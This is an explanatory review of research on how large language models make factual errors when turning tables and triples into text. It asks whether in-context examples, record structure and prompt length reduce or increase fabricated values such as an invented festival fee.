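A model can copy every value correctly and still attach one to the wrong name. In one of the ice hockey records that Kasner and Dušek used, the home team, Kristall Saratov, lost 1-5 to HC Norilsk. Llama 2 copied the teams and the score but wrote that Kristall Saratov "won the game with a final score of 1-5" and had led throughout. Mistral described the same game as a 1-0 home win, apparently because it mistook the third-period score for the final one.

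Models can mix up dates in the same way. In a weather forecast for the German town of Niemegk, GPT-3.5 gave 9.55 degrees as the highest temperature on 4 January, but that value was for 3 January. A simple check that searches the record for each number in the text misses such errors, because all the numbers are there.

The direction of a relation can also be unclear. A triple such as "Anna | mother | Maria" could mean that Maria is Anna's mother or that Anna is Maria's. In pilot tests, Axelsson and Skantze found that both GPT-3.5 and human readers often mixed up the direction of "mother", "father", "child" and "godparent", so they changed the labels to forms such as "has mother" before the main experiment. This change takes little effort and makes the record clearer for people too.

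Kochelka and colleagues counted such errors in more recent models. In texts from the large models, the judge found a wrong relation between correct entities in 0.7% to 1.3% of cases and a reversed relation in 0.4% to 0.8%. In texts from the small models, it found wrong relations in 4.1% to 6.1% of cases and reversed relations in 2.6% to 2.9%. Each range covers records that the models themselves had classified as true, altered or fictional.

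A wrong value can also come from a different record. Kasner and Dušek had no room for complete in-context examples, so they tried adding only the text of an example, without its record. The models then used names from that text when describing the actual record, and the researchers dropped the idea. They did not count how often this happened, and a complete example might do less harm because it would show the model where the names came from. But every in-context example adds names and numbers that the model could copy by mistake, such as the fees of 18 and 25 euros in the two-shot festival prompt.

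### Badly structured and very long records

Some mix-ups start with the way somebody has stored the data. Reiter, in *Well structured input data helps LLMs*, a blog post from 2024, describes a record of a US Senate election from the ToTTo dataset. It held all the results in one string. His student Barkavi Sundararajan split the string into fields:

```
String   Dan Sullivan (Republican) 48.0% Mark Begich (Democratic) 45.8% ...
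Fields   {"candidate": "Dan Sullivan", "party": "Republican", "% votes": 48.0}, ...
```

In the string, 48.0% appears between two names, and only the order shows that it belongs to Sullivan. In the structured version, each candidate has a separate object with a labelled vote share. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 produced generic information about the election when given the string, but summarised the result accurately when given the structured version.

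Sundararajan's paper, *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024), applied this kind of correction to tables about politics. It split cells that contained several values and added missing data. According to Reiter, the full set of corrections reduced content errors by 52% for Llama 2 7B and by 76% for Llama 2 13B. The number of error-free texts also seems to have risen.

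These effects are large for a change that leaves the model untouched, but they come from several corrections combined, so it is unclear how much splitting up the cells achieved by itself. The texts also left out more of the expected information after the corrections, which the researchers could not explain. These omissions may account for part of the improvement, because a text with less information has fewer chances to be wrong. The study covered only one subject area and two kinds of model, Llama 2 and the older T5.

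The evidence on long records is mixed. Niu and colleagues divided their business descriptions into three equal groups by input length. The descriptions averaged 1.51 wrong passages for the shortest inputs, 1.48 for the middle group and 1.49 for the longest, which ran to 731 words. Kochelka and colleagues found that the average score fell from 4.53 for a single triple to 4.36 for sets of four to nine. The drop was steeper for some small models, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 4.95 at every length.

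*Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences* (Osuji, Mille and colleagues, 2025) used much larger records, with 8 to 69 triples about people and cities. Two LLM judges, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated 21 texts from each system on a scale of 1 to 7, three for each of seven size ranges. The scores of the strongest models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, fell only moderately as the records grew.

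These models were better at including all the information in the records than at avoiding additions. On additions, texts by a human writer and by a rule-based system scored about as well as the models' texts or better. For the same English records, the human texts averaged 191 words, compared with 279 for GPT-4.1 and 315 for Claude. Many of the additions may well be in the extra words, although the study did not test this.

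The judges' scores for additions are also less certain than those for omissions. Osuji and colleagues tested the omission scores by cutting 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences from the human texts, and the scores fell as more was cut. They did not run a similar test with planted additions. Claude was also judging its own texts, and three records per size range is very few.

A record's length may matter less than the number of similar values in it. The weather data in Kasner and Dušek's study originally came in three-hour steps over five days, so the same fields recurred up to 40 times with slightly different numbers. Kasner and Dušek removed some of the steps to save space, but these records still led to the most errors. A long biography has fewer values to confuse because each fact appears once under its own label. No study here varied one factor while holding the other constant.

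### Error rates from 2023 to 2026

The published error rates seem to show enormous progress:

| Study | Models | Records | Errors counted | Texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelsson and Skantze, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 7 triples | Additions | 13–17% |
| Kasner and Dušek, 2024 | Three open models with 7 billion parameters | Weather, phones, ice hockey, health data, Wikidata | All kinds, including poor style | 76–86% |
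| Niu and colleagues, 2024 | Six models from 2023 | Business data and customer reviews | Contradictions and additions | 26–95% |
| Kochelka and colleagues, 2026 | Two open models above 100 billion parameters | 1–9 triples | Additions | 0.6–0.7% |

Axelsson and Skantze describe their rate as around 10% to 15%, but their counts of 9, 10 and 12 texts out of 70 come to 13% to 17%. The range for Kasner and Dušek comes from human annotators. GPT-4 found errors in 89% to 94% of the same texts. Of the 6,198 business descriptions, 68.6% had an error, with rates from 26% for GPT-3.5 to 95% for Llama 2 13B.

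These figures are not comparable enough to show a trend. Three of the studies tested GPT-3.5 and found errors in 15%, 61% and 26% of its texts, respectively. They used slightly different versions of the model, but most of the variation probably comes from the tasks and from what the annotators counted as errors. Even within Kasner and Dušek's study, people found errors in 38% of GPT-3.5's texts about Wikidata entries and 76% of those about ice hockey games. The error rate could therefore fall from 80% in one study to 0.7% in another even if the models had not improved.

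The first and last rows are the easiest to compare, since both studies used short sets of triples, no in-context examples, and true, altered and fictional records. The drop from about 15% to under 1% probably reflects real progress, but how much is uncertain. Axelsson and Skantze marked subtle additions such as "was survived by", which an LLM judge might not flag. With a second judge, the rate for the large models in the 2026 study was 3.2% to 10.7%.

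Because the judge gave whole marks, the average scores of the two large models also limit how many of their texts can have scored below 5. That share is at most about 4% for gpt-oss-120b (average 4.96) and 10% for Qwen3.5 122B (4.90). These limits cover every fault the judge penalised, including omissions and text in the wrong language.

Small models did far worse overall, with averages from 3.49 to 4.12, but much of that gap depends on the language. As a group they scored 4.70 in English, compared with 4.97 for the large models. In Upper Sorbian they scored 1.43 and often failed to produce a proper sentence. For someone who needs English text, the difference between large and small models is therefore much smaller than the overall averages suggest.

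None of these studies reports errors in fees or prices separately. *SPOR* comes closest, but it combines prices with ratings and uses placeholders instead of real values. An overall error rate is a poor substitute, because the fee can be blank in many records, while the name and date are almost always present. Anyone who publishes fees would have to check a sample of their own texts, including enough from records with blank fees to see how the model handles them.

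## The case that in-context examples reduce errors

General instructions to stick to the record made little or no difference in the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Kochelka and colleagues, possibly because such instructions specify the goal but leave many details of the task open. The case for in-context examples is that they can settle those details.

### What an example specifies

The zero-shot prompt for Cedar limits the description to one or two sentences and to facts in the table. It doesn't specify whether the description should cover every field, compare Cedar with the other festivals or praise it. A model fills these gaps with whatever is common in its training data, and festival descriptions often contain praise, comparisons and a fee.

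A single finished description, such as "Alder had 12 concerts and 4,200 visitors. The fee was 18 euros.", shows the length, the plain tone and the fields to mention. It also contains no ranking, so a model that imitates it will make fewer claims that require computation and have fewer chances to get one wrong.

Examples can also show how to read a field. *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation* (Schneider, Klettner and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt with three examples. In the first, a triple links the Tennessee Titans to Mike Mularkey through the property "coach", and the text identifies Mularkey as the Titans' coach rather than the reverse. Another example turns the date 2009-06-01 into 1 June 2009, which shows that the month comes before the day in the record.

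Recent models still misread fields when the prompt explains too little. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) first gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini only the words "Generate text from graph" and a set of triples, with the letters H, R and T marking the parts of each triple. The model often treated the letters as names and wrote about "Entity H". When a triple gave the footballer Abel Hernandez's club, the model wrote that he "is a club".

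Priyanka and colleagues removed these errors with more detailed instructions rather than examples, so specific instructions can prevent some of the errors that examples prevent. But whoever writes the instructions has to anticipate each misreading, while an example can prevent misreadings its writer never considered. None of the studies here compares an example with an equally specific instruction.

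### An example with a blank fee

The argument is strongest for blank fields. Suppose the table has a fourth festival, Dogwood, which also has no fee, and Dogwood replaces Birch as the second example:

```
Describe the festival named at the end in one or two sentences.
Use only facts from the table.

Table:
festival | concerts | visitors | fee in euros
Alder | 12 | 4200 | 18
Birch | 9 | 6100 | 25
Cedar | 15 | 5300 |
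Dogwood | 7 | 3900 |

Festival: Alder
Description: Alder had 12 concerts and 4,200 visitors. The fee was 18 euros.

Festival: Dogwood
Description: Dogwood had 7 concerts and 3,900 visitors.

Festival: Cedar
Description:
```

In the earlier two-shot prompt, both descriptions ended with a fee. Two rules fit that pattern: always end with the fee, or give the fee if the table lists one. A model that follows the first rule has to invent a fee for Cedar. Dogwood's description fits only the second rule.

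The model may start to invent a fee after the words "5,300 visitors." In the earlier prompt, every description continued with "The fee was", which makes a number likely to follow. The new prompt includes a description that ends at that point, for a row whose fee is also blank. This should make the model more likely to stop there too, although it could still add a fee.

Alder's description has to stay in the prompt. If Dogwood were the only example, it would also fit the rule "never mention a fee", and the model might leave out fees that the table lists. The prompt writer can also choose another way to treat blanks. If Dogwood's description ended with "The table lists no fee.", the model would probably write the same about Cedar. If it ended with "Entry was free.", the model could copy that mistake for every blank.

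Even with an example, the model still has to do the arithmetic. A description that calls Birch the best attended festival shows that descriptions can include rankings, but the model must work out Cedar's rank itself. In the tests by Eida and colleagues, nearly all of Llama 3.1 70B's sets contained all five kinds of statement that the prompt illustrated, yet about a quarter of the statements were false.

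### Usable output from weak models

The clearest benefit of examples in the older experiments is that weak models start doing the task at all. Schneider and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on the 1,779 test records of WebNLG, with no examples and with three examples. The models were GPT-3.5; LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta; Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on ChatGPT conversations; and LLaMA-FT-7B, a version the researchers trained on WebNLG itself.

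They scored all the texts against the reference texts. Two researchers also read a sample of 75 zero-shot and 75 few-shot outputs with the lowest scores and marked as inaccurate those that stated something false or omitted a fact. BLEU scores here and below are on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Model | BLEU, no examples | BLEU, three examples | Inaccurate, no examples | Inaccurate, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
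| LLaMA-7B | 15 | 38 | 60% | 61% |
| Vicuna-7B | 27 | 43 | 41% | 48% |
| LLaMA-FT-7B | 52 | 53 | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41 | 44 | 13% | 11% |

LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B gained 23 and 16 BLEU points, but their texts did not become more accurate. For the other two models, the number of inaccurate texts fell by one or two out of 75.

The examples mainly improved the form of the texts. Without examples, 65% of LLaMA's outputs in the sample and 27% of Vicuna's failed to do the task, for instance by just repeating the triples. With three examples, these failures no longer occurred. Database spellings such as "The_Two_Towers" also disappeared.

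The 60% and 41% in the table exclude outputs that did not do the task, which hides part of the change. Without examples, about 14 of 100 low-scoring requests to LLaMA produced a text that did the task and had no inaccuracy. With examples, 39 did. But the number of inaccurate texts also rose, from 21 to 61, because requests that had visibly failed now produced proper sentences. This can be worse for a publisher, because a fluent sentence with a wrong fact is harder to filter out than a repeated list of triples.

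Some of the rise in BLEU comes from style. The human writers of WebNLG packed a lot into each sentence, while GPT-3.5 tended to spread the same facts over several. Imitating the compact style raises the score even if both versions are correct. Models also copied the label "Output text" from the examples, and the table shows scores after the researchers deleted such remnants. Without this cleanup, GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower with examples than without them. The study shows that examples improved form and brought the output closer to the reference, but it does not show that they reduced false claims.

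Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, had a similar problem with LogicNLG, where a model has to write five statements about a table. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reliably follow the instructions without an example, so the researchers tested the other nine models, including Llama 2 70B, only with examples. There is therefore no baseline for judging whether the examples made those models more faithful.

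Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues (2025) later found an even larger effect of this kind in *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation*. They had Llama 3.1 8B describe sets of triples in Russian. In one setup, the prompt also contained related sentences from Russian Wikipedia. Without examples, BLEU was between 1.5 and 5.9 on six test sets. With four randomly chosen examples, it rose to between 16.6 and 28.8. The near-zero scores suggest that the zero-shot texts had the wrong form altogether, so most of the increase probably reflects format.

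Nikiforovskaya and colleagues tried zero, two and four examples in prompts without the Wikipedia sentences, and report only that four worked best. In their human evaluation, which covered faithfulness, three native speakers compared texts for 150 records. On unfamiliar records, they ranked the prompts without Wikipedia sentences highest, the prompts with them second and a fine-tuned model last. Both kinds of prompt included four examples, so the ranking does not show what the examples contributed.

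### Closer matches to the reference text

Examples also seem to help when a model is weak in the language it has to write in. In *Data-to-text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages with GPT-3.5*, Lorandi and Belz (2023) prompted a GPT-3.5 model to write texts in Irish, Maltese, Welsh and Breton from WebNLG triples. They compared prompts with no examples to prompts with two. They also had the model write in English and translated the result with Google Translate, which did not cover Breton at the time.

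| Language | Direct, no examples | Direct, two examples | Via English, no examples | Via English, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 13.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Maltese | 13.0 | 15.4 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| Welsh | 15.9 | 19.0 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| Breton | 15.2 | 17.2 | | |

Two examples raised BLEU by 2 to 3 points when the model wrote in the target language, but by less than 1 point, if at all, when it wrote in English. Lorandi and Belz suggest that the examples partly make up for the model's limited knowledge of the target languages and help little in English. They did not measure faithfulness, so their results show only that the output matched the reference more closely.

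The gains of the small models in the WebNLG test fit the same explanation. If examples mostly supply what a model lacks, they should matter less as models improve. But Iravani and Conrad (2024), in *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation*, found the opposite pattern. They tested Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3, with 14 billion, using zero, one and three examples. Their data came from WikiBio, ToTTo and a set of Wikipedia biographies created after both models had come out, which the models were therefore unlikely to have seen in training. These are the BLEU scores:

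| Records | Model | No examples | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | Llama 3 70B | 25.6 | 26.7 | 28.5 |
| | Phi-3 14B | 34.8 | 30.9 | 23.5 |
| New Wikipedia pages | Llama 3 70B | 25.0 | 25.3 | 30.5 |
| | Phi-3 14B | 24.4 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| ToTTo | Llama 3 70B | 44.6 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| | Phi-3 14B | 42.1 | 47.6 | 45.6 |

With three examples, Llama 3 improved on all three datasets, while Phi-3 gained less on two of them and lost 11 points on WikiBio. Iravani and Conrad suspect that the smaller model could not handle the longer prompts. A model may therefore need both room for improvement and enough ability to use the examples.

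The larger gain on the new pages could mean that examples help more when a model has not seen the data before, as Iravani and Conrad argue. But the set of new pages was probably very small. If the study's LLM judge gave only whole-number scores, the averages imply just 16 to 18 pages per prompt.

A higher BLEU score is especially weak evidence of faithfulness on WikiBio, because a model can raise its score by adding the kinds of facts that appear in the reference texts but not in the records. Merimi and colleagues also found that on ToTTo, a closer match to the reference did not consistently come with greater faithfulness.

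Priyanka and colleagues ran a replication with two current models, GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-E4B (a small model from Google), on WebNLG with zero to five examples. For each record, a program picked the examples with the most similar triples. Both models' scores rose up to three examples and then fell. The rise supports the older findings, but all the measures used the reference texts, so the test does not show whether the models made fewer false claims with three examples than with none.

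### Fewer false claims

Only a few of these studies checked directly whether texts written with examples contained fewer false claims. For LogicNLG, Zhao and colleagues had people label each statement as supported by the table or not. With no examples, 90% of GPT-4's statements were supported, compared with 89% with two examples. The figure was 92% when the two examples also included written reasoning, such as which column to search for the highest score.

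The highest figure is not clear evidence that examples help, because the study did not test a zero-shot prompt with the same reasoning. The 2-point gain could come from the reasoning, the examples or chance.

Four automatic checkers gave conflicting results. SP-Acc turns each statement into a small program and runs it on the table. The others are trained models that classify statements as supported or not. The table shows the percentage of statements that passed, for prompts without written reasoning:

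| Checker | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, two examples | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Acc | 54.2 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 55.4 |
| NLI-Acc | 87.6 | 78.4 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| TAPAS-Acc | 81.6 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| TAPEX-Acc | 79.4 | 81.2 | 91.0 | 89.6 |

Examples greatly improved scores on SP-Acc but lowered them on NLI-Acc. Scores from the other two checkers, which agreed better with human judgments in a separate comparison, changed by less than 3 points in either direction. Zhao and colleagues concluded that more examples do not always help on this task. The study does not show that examples reduced false claims by these two models, which could already do the task.

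This matches the sports reports in the study by Chiang and colleagues, where examples also made little difference.

The most favourable evidence concerns missing information. Besides using the three datasets, Iravani and Conrad had the models write biographies of mathematicians from the records of MaRDI, a research data initiative. These records come from several sources and are often incomplete, and the researchers noticed that most hallucinations occurred when information was missing.

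MaRDI has no reference biographies, so the researchers made their own examples. They had the model write biographies without examples, then corrected some by hand. For the three-shot prompt, they chose both texts that had turned out well and texts that had needed heavy editing. One example had a record with missing information, like Dogwood in the festival prompt.

One test record contained little more than the first name David, the occupation "researcher" and an engineering school in Strasbourg. With no examples, Llama 3 added that David had made significant contributions to his field and earned the respect of his peers. With one example, it wrote a shorter text but still called him a respected expert. With three, it wrote a single sentence with his name, occupation and degree. Iravani and Conrad think the example with missing information taught the model to leave out details that the record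 didn't contain. Even with three examples, Phi-3 still invented details, including a background in environmental engineering.

The examples appear to have reduced unsupported claims here, at least for Llama 3. But Iravani and Conrad relied on manual inspection and report no error counts for the biographies. The additions about David were also mostly vague praise rather than invented numbers or names, so this case provides little direct evidence about fees.

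The study also used Llama 3 as a judge. When Llama 3 also wrote the biographies, their average consistency score rose from 4.44 with no examples to 4.55 with one and 5.00 with three. This fits the impression from the manual evaluation, but Iravani and Conrad considered the judge unreliable, partly because it gave close to full marks to almost everything on the Wikipedia datasets.

They read ten randomly chosen samples for each of those datasets. They saw slightly fewer hallucinations from Llama 3 on WikiBio when the prompt had examples, and no improvement from Phi-3. Ten texts are far too few to measure a rare error. If 8% of texts contain an invented fact, a sample of ten will contain fewer than one such text on average. Detecting a drop from 8% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would require checking about 550 texts for each prompt.

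More recent work has not filled this gap. *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation Using Large Language Models* (Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov, 2025) reported that its way of prompting a general-purpose model reduced factual hallucinations. According to Priyanka and colleagues, the paper tested GPT-4o with zero-shot prompts and with few-shot prompts that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and performance improved with more detailed prompts. This result supports careful prompting in general, but the improvement cannot be credited to the examples alone.

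Priyanka and colleagues checked some texts by hand, but only ones written with examples in the prompt. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, received three similar examples for each of 110 WebNLG records. None of its texts contradicted the record or got a name wrong, but 9 (8%) added plausible details that were not in the record. Given the sample size, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%.

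Three well-matched examples did not eliminate additions, even with a large current model. Whether they reduced them is unknown, because nobody checked the same records without examples. An LLM judge would not have settled the question, since the two that the researchers tested missed nearly all of these additions. The prompt also prohibited explanations and commentary, but it did not explicitly limit the model to facts from the triples.

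### From none to a few

Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing no examples with one to four. Schneider and colleagues compared zero with three, and Lorandi and Belz compared zero with two. These comparisons cannot show whether one example would have been enough or whether ten would have been better.

Where studies tested intermediate numbers of examples, the results did not rise steadily. On ToTTo, one example lowered Llama 3's BLEU score by 1.5 points, and adding two more raised it by 8.3. On LogicNLG, 91.0% of GPT-4's statements passed the TAPEX check with no examples, 88.0% with one and 89.6% with two. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Zhao and colleagues generated the texts with random sampling.

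In Iravani and Conrad's tests, the examples changed in content as well as number. The one-shot prompt for the mathematicians used a well-written biography, and only the three-shot prompt included a record with missing information. So the improvement for David could have come from that one example rather than from having three.

If examples help because they specify the task, the first few should provide most of the benefit. Alder's description already shows the length, the tone and the order of the fields, so a description of another festival with a complete row would add little. Dogwood's description adds something new because it shows what to do when the fee is blank. By this reasoning, ten more descriptions like Alder's would not stop a model from inventing a fee for Cedar, and they could make an invented fee more likely, since each ends with a fee.

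## The case that more examples do not help, or make errors worse

To find out whether extra examples cause errors, researchers have to vary the number of examples and check every output against its record. Hardly any published experiments do both. In the most direct one, from October 2026, all five models scored highest for faithfulness when the prompt had no examples.

### Closer to the reference text, further from the table

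Merimi and colleagues gave each model the same 500 records from ToTTo and took the in-context examples from another 5,000. They kept only the highlighted cells, so the records were short. One full record was "Argentine films of 1950 : Don Fulgencio". Each example paired such a record with its reference text.

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generate text from left to right. MDLM and LLaDA are diffusion models, and the fifth model is a version of LLaDA that the researchers fine-tuned on ToTTo. The entailment scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

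| Model (parameters) | Measure | 0 examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117 million) | BLEU | 3.45 | 4.64 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 2.40 |
| | Entailment | 0.518 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.265 | 0.302 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | BLEU | 2.61 | 5.74 | 3.99 | 3.21 | 3.54 |
| | Entailment | 0.443 | 0.317 | 0.309 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| MDLM (0.6 billion) | BLEU | 4.73 | 5.22 | 6.79 | 6.70 | 7.93 |
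| | Entailment | 0.274 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.191 |
| LLaDA (8 billion) | BLEU | 11.25 | 21.54 | 21.83 | 21.96 | 20.73 |
| | Entailment | 0.781 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 0.516 | 0.565 |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned (8 billion) | BLEU | 12.09 | 24.15 | 23.28 | 23.91 | 21.99 |
| | Entailment | 0.726 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.552 |

A single example nearly doubled LLaDA's BLEU score but lowered its entailment score from 0.781 to 0.623. Someone who looked only at BLEU would conclude that the example had greatly improved the output.

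Most of the fall in entailment comes with the first example. Averaged over the five models, the score is 0.55 with no examples, 0.35 with one, 0.39 with three, 0.35 with five and 0.36 with ten. Beyond the first example, GPT-Neo's score keeps falling, MDLM's hardly changes, and those of GPT-2 and the fine-tuned LLaDA partly recover. The original LLaDA's score drops again at five examples and rises slightly at ten, though that rise could be chance. The study therefore supports leaving examples out more strongly than it supports limiting their number.

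It is also unclear how the researchers chose the examples. The main text presents them as a random sample, but the appendix describes a search for the records most similar to the one in the prompt, with the best matches first. If the appendix is right, each added example matched the record less well than the ones before it, so the number of examples and their relevance changed together.

The entailment score may also favour the zero-shot texts. An output that just repeats "Argentine films of 1950 : Don Fulgencio" follows from the record, while a proper sentence requires the checker to infer that Don Fulgencio is a film. GPT-2's results suggest this bias. Without examples it scored 0.518, about the same as LLaDA with five examples (0.516), although LLaDA is far better at the task.

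Lower entailment also does not necessarily mean more contradictions. With one example, the average probability of a contradiction was only 0.013 for LLaDA. Checkers of this kind usually have a third class for texts that the source neither supports nor contradicts, which would account for most of the missing probability. Texts in that class could contain invented names, but also harmless rewording. The 0.158 fall in entailment therefore does not mean that 16% more texts contained a fabrication.

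Human evaluators read only texts written with three examples, so their judgments can't show whether examples helped or hurt. They read 30 texts per model and none from MDLM. They judged 47% of LLaDA's texts faithful, 27% of the fine-tuned version's, and none from GPT-2 or GPT-Neo. The errors often had little to do with the record. Given one example in its prompt, GPT-2 described Don Fulgencio as a former professional footballer. All five models are small, and none is close to a current frontier system.

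### Chart summaries from 2023

*Do LLMs Work on Charts?* (Do, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment with a much stronger model for its time, found that a few examples helped but more did harm. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 summarised charts from the Pew and Statista benchmarks and wrote paragraph-length answers to questions about charts from OpenCQA. Instead of the image, the model received the chart's title and the text that a program had read from the image. This text is messier than a database record because a number can lose its connection to its label.

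The researchers took 300 random charts from each benchmark, tried one, three, six and nine hand-picked examples, and scored the output with QAFactEval. They found that beyond a certain point, adding examples could lead to more factual errors. With the same model, three examples worked best for summaries and six for long answers, and they used those numbers in their main tests.

The main tests also included prompts without examples. Below are the QAFactEval scores, as percentages, for text-davinci-003 and for Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google:

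| Task | text-davinci-003, no examples | text-davinci-003, with examples | Flan-T5 XXL, no examples | Flan-T5 XXL, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 25.85 | 27.19 | 13.97 | 5.61 |
| Summaries, Pew | 18.44 | 31.17 | 19.36 | 18.29 |
| Summaries, Statista | 25.31 | 49.88 | 23.98 | 34.05 |

Examples nearly doubled text-davinci-003's score on Statista and raised it a lot on Pew. With examples, Flan-T5 XXL improved on Statista but lost more than half its score on long answers. Part of the gain may come from the instructions, since the zero-shot prompts told the model to work step by step in a single prompt, without showing what a good summary looks like. Do and colleagues describe QAFactEval as using a model to answer questions about the input from the generated text, so omissions could also lower the score.

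Good examples did not prevent errors in claims the model had to compute from the data. One summary correctly gave 8,269.54 kg for 2019 but then called 2011's 6,348.43 kg the largest amount.

These results disagree with those of Merimi and colleagues about the first few examples, perhaps partly because the studies used different measures. A text that only repeats a few cells can have a high entailment score but contain the answers to few questions about the input.

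### Flat results and a counterexample

In several other studies, extra examples made almost no difference. These include Chiang and colleagues' study of sports reports and Zhao and colleagues' study, for the GPT-4 statements that people labelled. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025) found much the same on a related task, in which models write the introduction to a research paper from information about it. An LLM judge scored faithfulness at 0.816 with no examples, 0.808 with one, 0.815 with two and 0.809 with three. A measure based on key phrases was just as flat, but the paper reports a higher entailment score with three examples.

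The clearest recent result in favour of examples comes from the reverse task, turning text into structured values. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten small models on converting 716 requests, such as one to keep processor use below 40%, into fields that a computer network could act on. Examples alone reduced the share of outputs with unsupported values or requirements for eight of the ten models. In the best setups, which combined examples with step-by-step reasoning, about 1% of responses had such an error.

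In this task, as in data-to-text generation, the model has to copy values faithfully and leave out what the input lacks. But the output is a few fields in a fixed format, and an example shows exactly which fields exist, while prose leaves more room to add something. Even in this fixed format, with examples and reasoning in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B added a location that the request had not mentioned.

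### Longer prompts

Each added example lengthens the prompt, and models can get worse at using information in long prompts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by placing irrelevant text between the information a model needed and the question. In the simplest task, the prompt listed 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. Llama 3.1 8B was right 96% of the time without the extra text. When about 7,000 tokens of essays separated the list from the question, its accuracy fell by more than half, although it could still recite the list almost as well.

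A model also adds three values from a list to get the total of 36 concerts at the three festivals, so a longer prompt could harm computed claims even when the model can still find each number. But two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, still solved every sum with up to 30,000 blank tokens in the prompt, although blanks are probably less distracting than essays. On school-level word problems, the same padding lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 to 8.5 percentage points and improved Gemini's.

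How much the added length matters depends on the size of the records. Ten ToTTo examples as short as Don Fulgencio's would add perhaps 1,000 tokens, far fewer than one of the health time series described earlier. Length is also a poor explanation for the results of Merimi and colleagues. The largest drop came with the first example, when the prompt had grown least, and going from five examples to ten raised the entailment score for three of the five models.

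Much longer prompts can increase fabrication. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open-weight models about sets of generated documents. Some of the questions concerned entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, or optional fields that a particular document left out. A specific answer to such a question is a fabrication, much like a fee for Cedar. These are the lowest fabrication rates that five of the models achieved at any sampling setting:

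| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 53.9% | not tested |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 made up more answers at 128,000 and 7 made up fewer. Differences between models were mostly larger than the effect of length. GLM 4.5 made up fewer answers at 128,000 tokens than any other model did at 32,000.

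Even the shortest of these prompts is far longer than a typical prompt with ten examples, so the rates are weak evidence about the effect of adding a few short examples. The longer prompts also contained more documents, and so more facts that a model could mix up. Roig works for Kamiwaza, a company that sells AI software to businesses, but has released the raw model outputs so that others can check the results.

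### Rival values in the prompt

To separate the effects of length and distraction, a researcher has to keep the length fixed and vary the content of the extra text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, did this with prompts that contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821," filler text, and a question about the code. The filler was either neutral, such as random words or numbers, or a series of sentences in the same form about other codes.

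Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the right code at least 96% of the time when the filler was neutral, even in prompts of 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the competing sentences replaced the filler.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were right 97% to 100% of the time without such a sentence and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one. Sentences about the codes of other things, such as a mountain, had little effect.

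The way these models use earlier text offers an explanation. To compute the next token, the model gives every earlier token a score s and turns the scores into shares of its attention:

share of the right sentence = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + sum of e^(s) over all other tokens)

Here s* is the score of the right sentence, treated as a single token for simplicity. Suppose e^(s*) is 100. A thousand neutral tokens that contribute 0.01 each add only 10 to the denominator, so the right sentence keeps 91% of the attention. If the denominator instead includes one rival sentence that also contributes 100, the right sentence keeps only half. Liu found that the measured share of attention predicted failures far better than prompt length. The experiment did not change the attention directly, so it does not prove that lost attention causes the errors.

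In the festival prompt, this suggests that the records of Alder and Birch should do little harm when the model looks up Cedar's number of concerts, because they give values for other festivals. Last year's record for Cedar would be a bad example because it would give a competing number for the same festival. Software that automatically picks the most similar records as examples could easily choose such a record.

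The comparison is limited because Liu's prompts always contained the right answer, whereas Cedar's fee is blank and 18 and 25 are the only fees in the prompt. The models in this test were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and only had to complete a sentence with a number.

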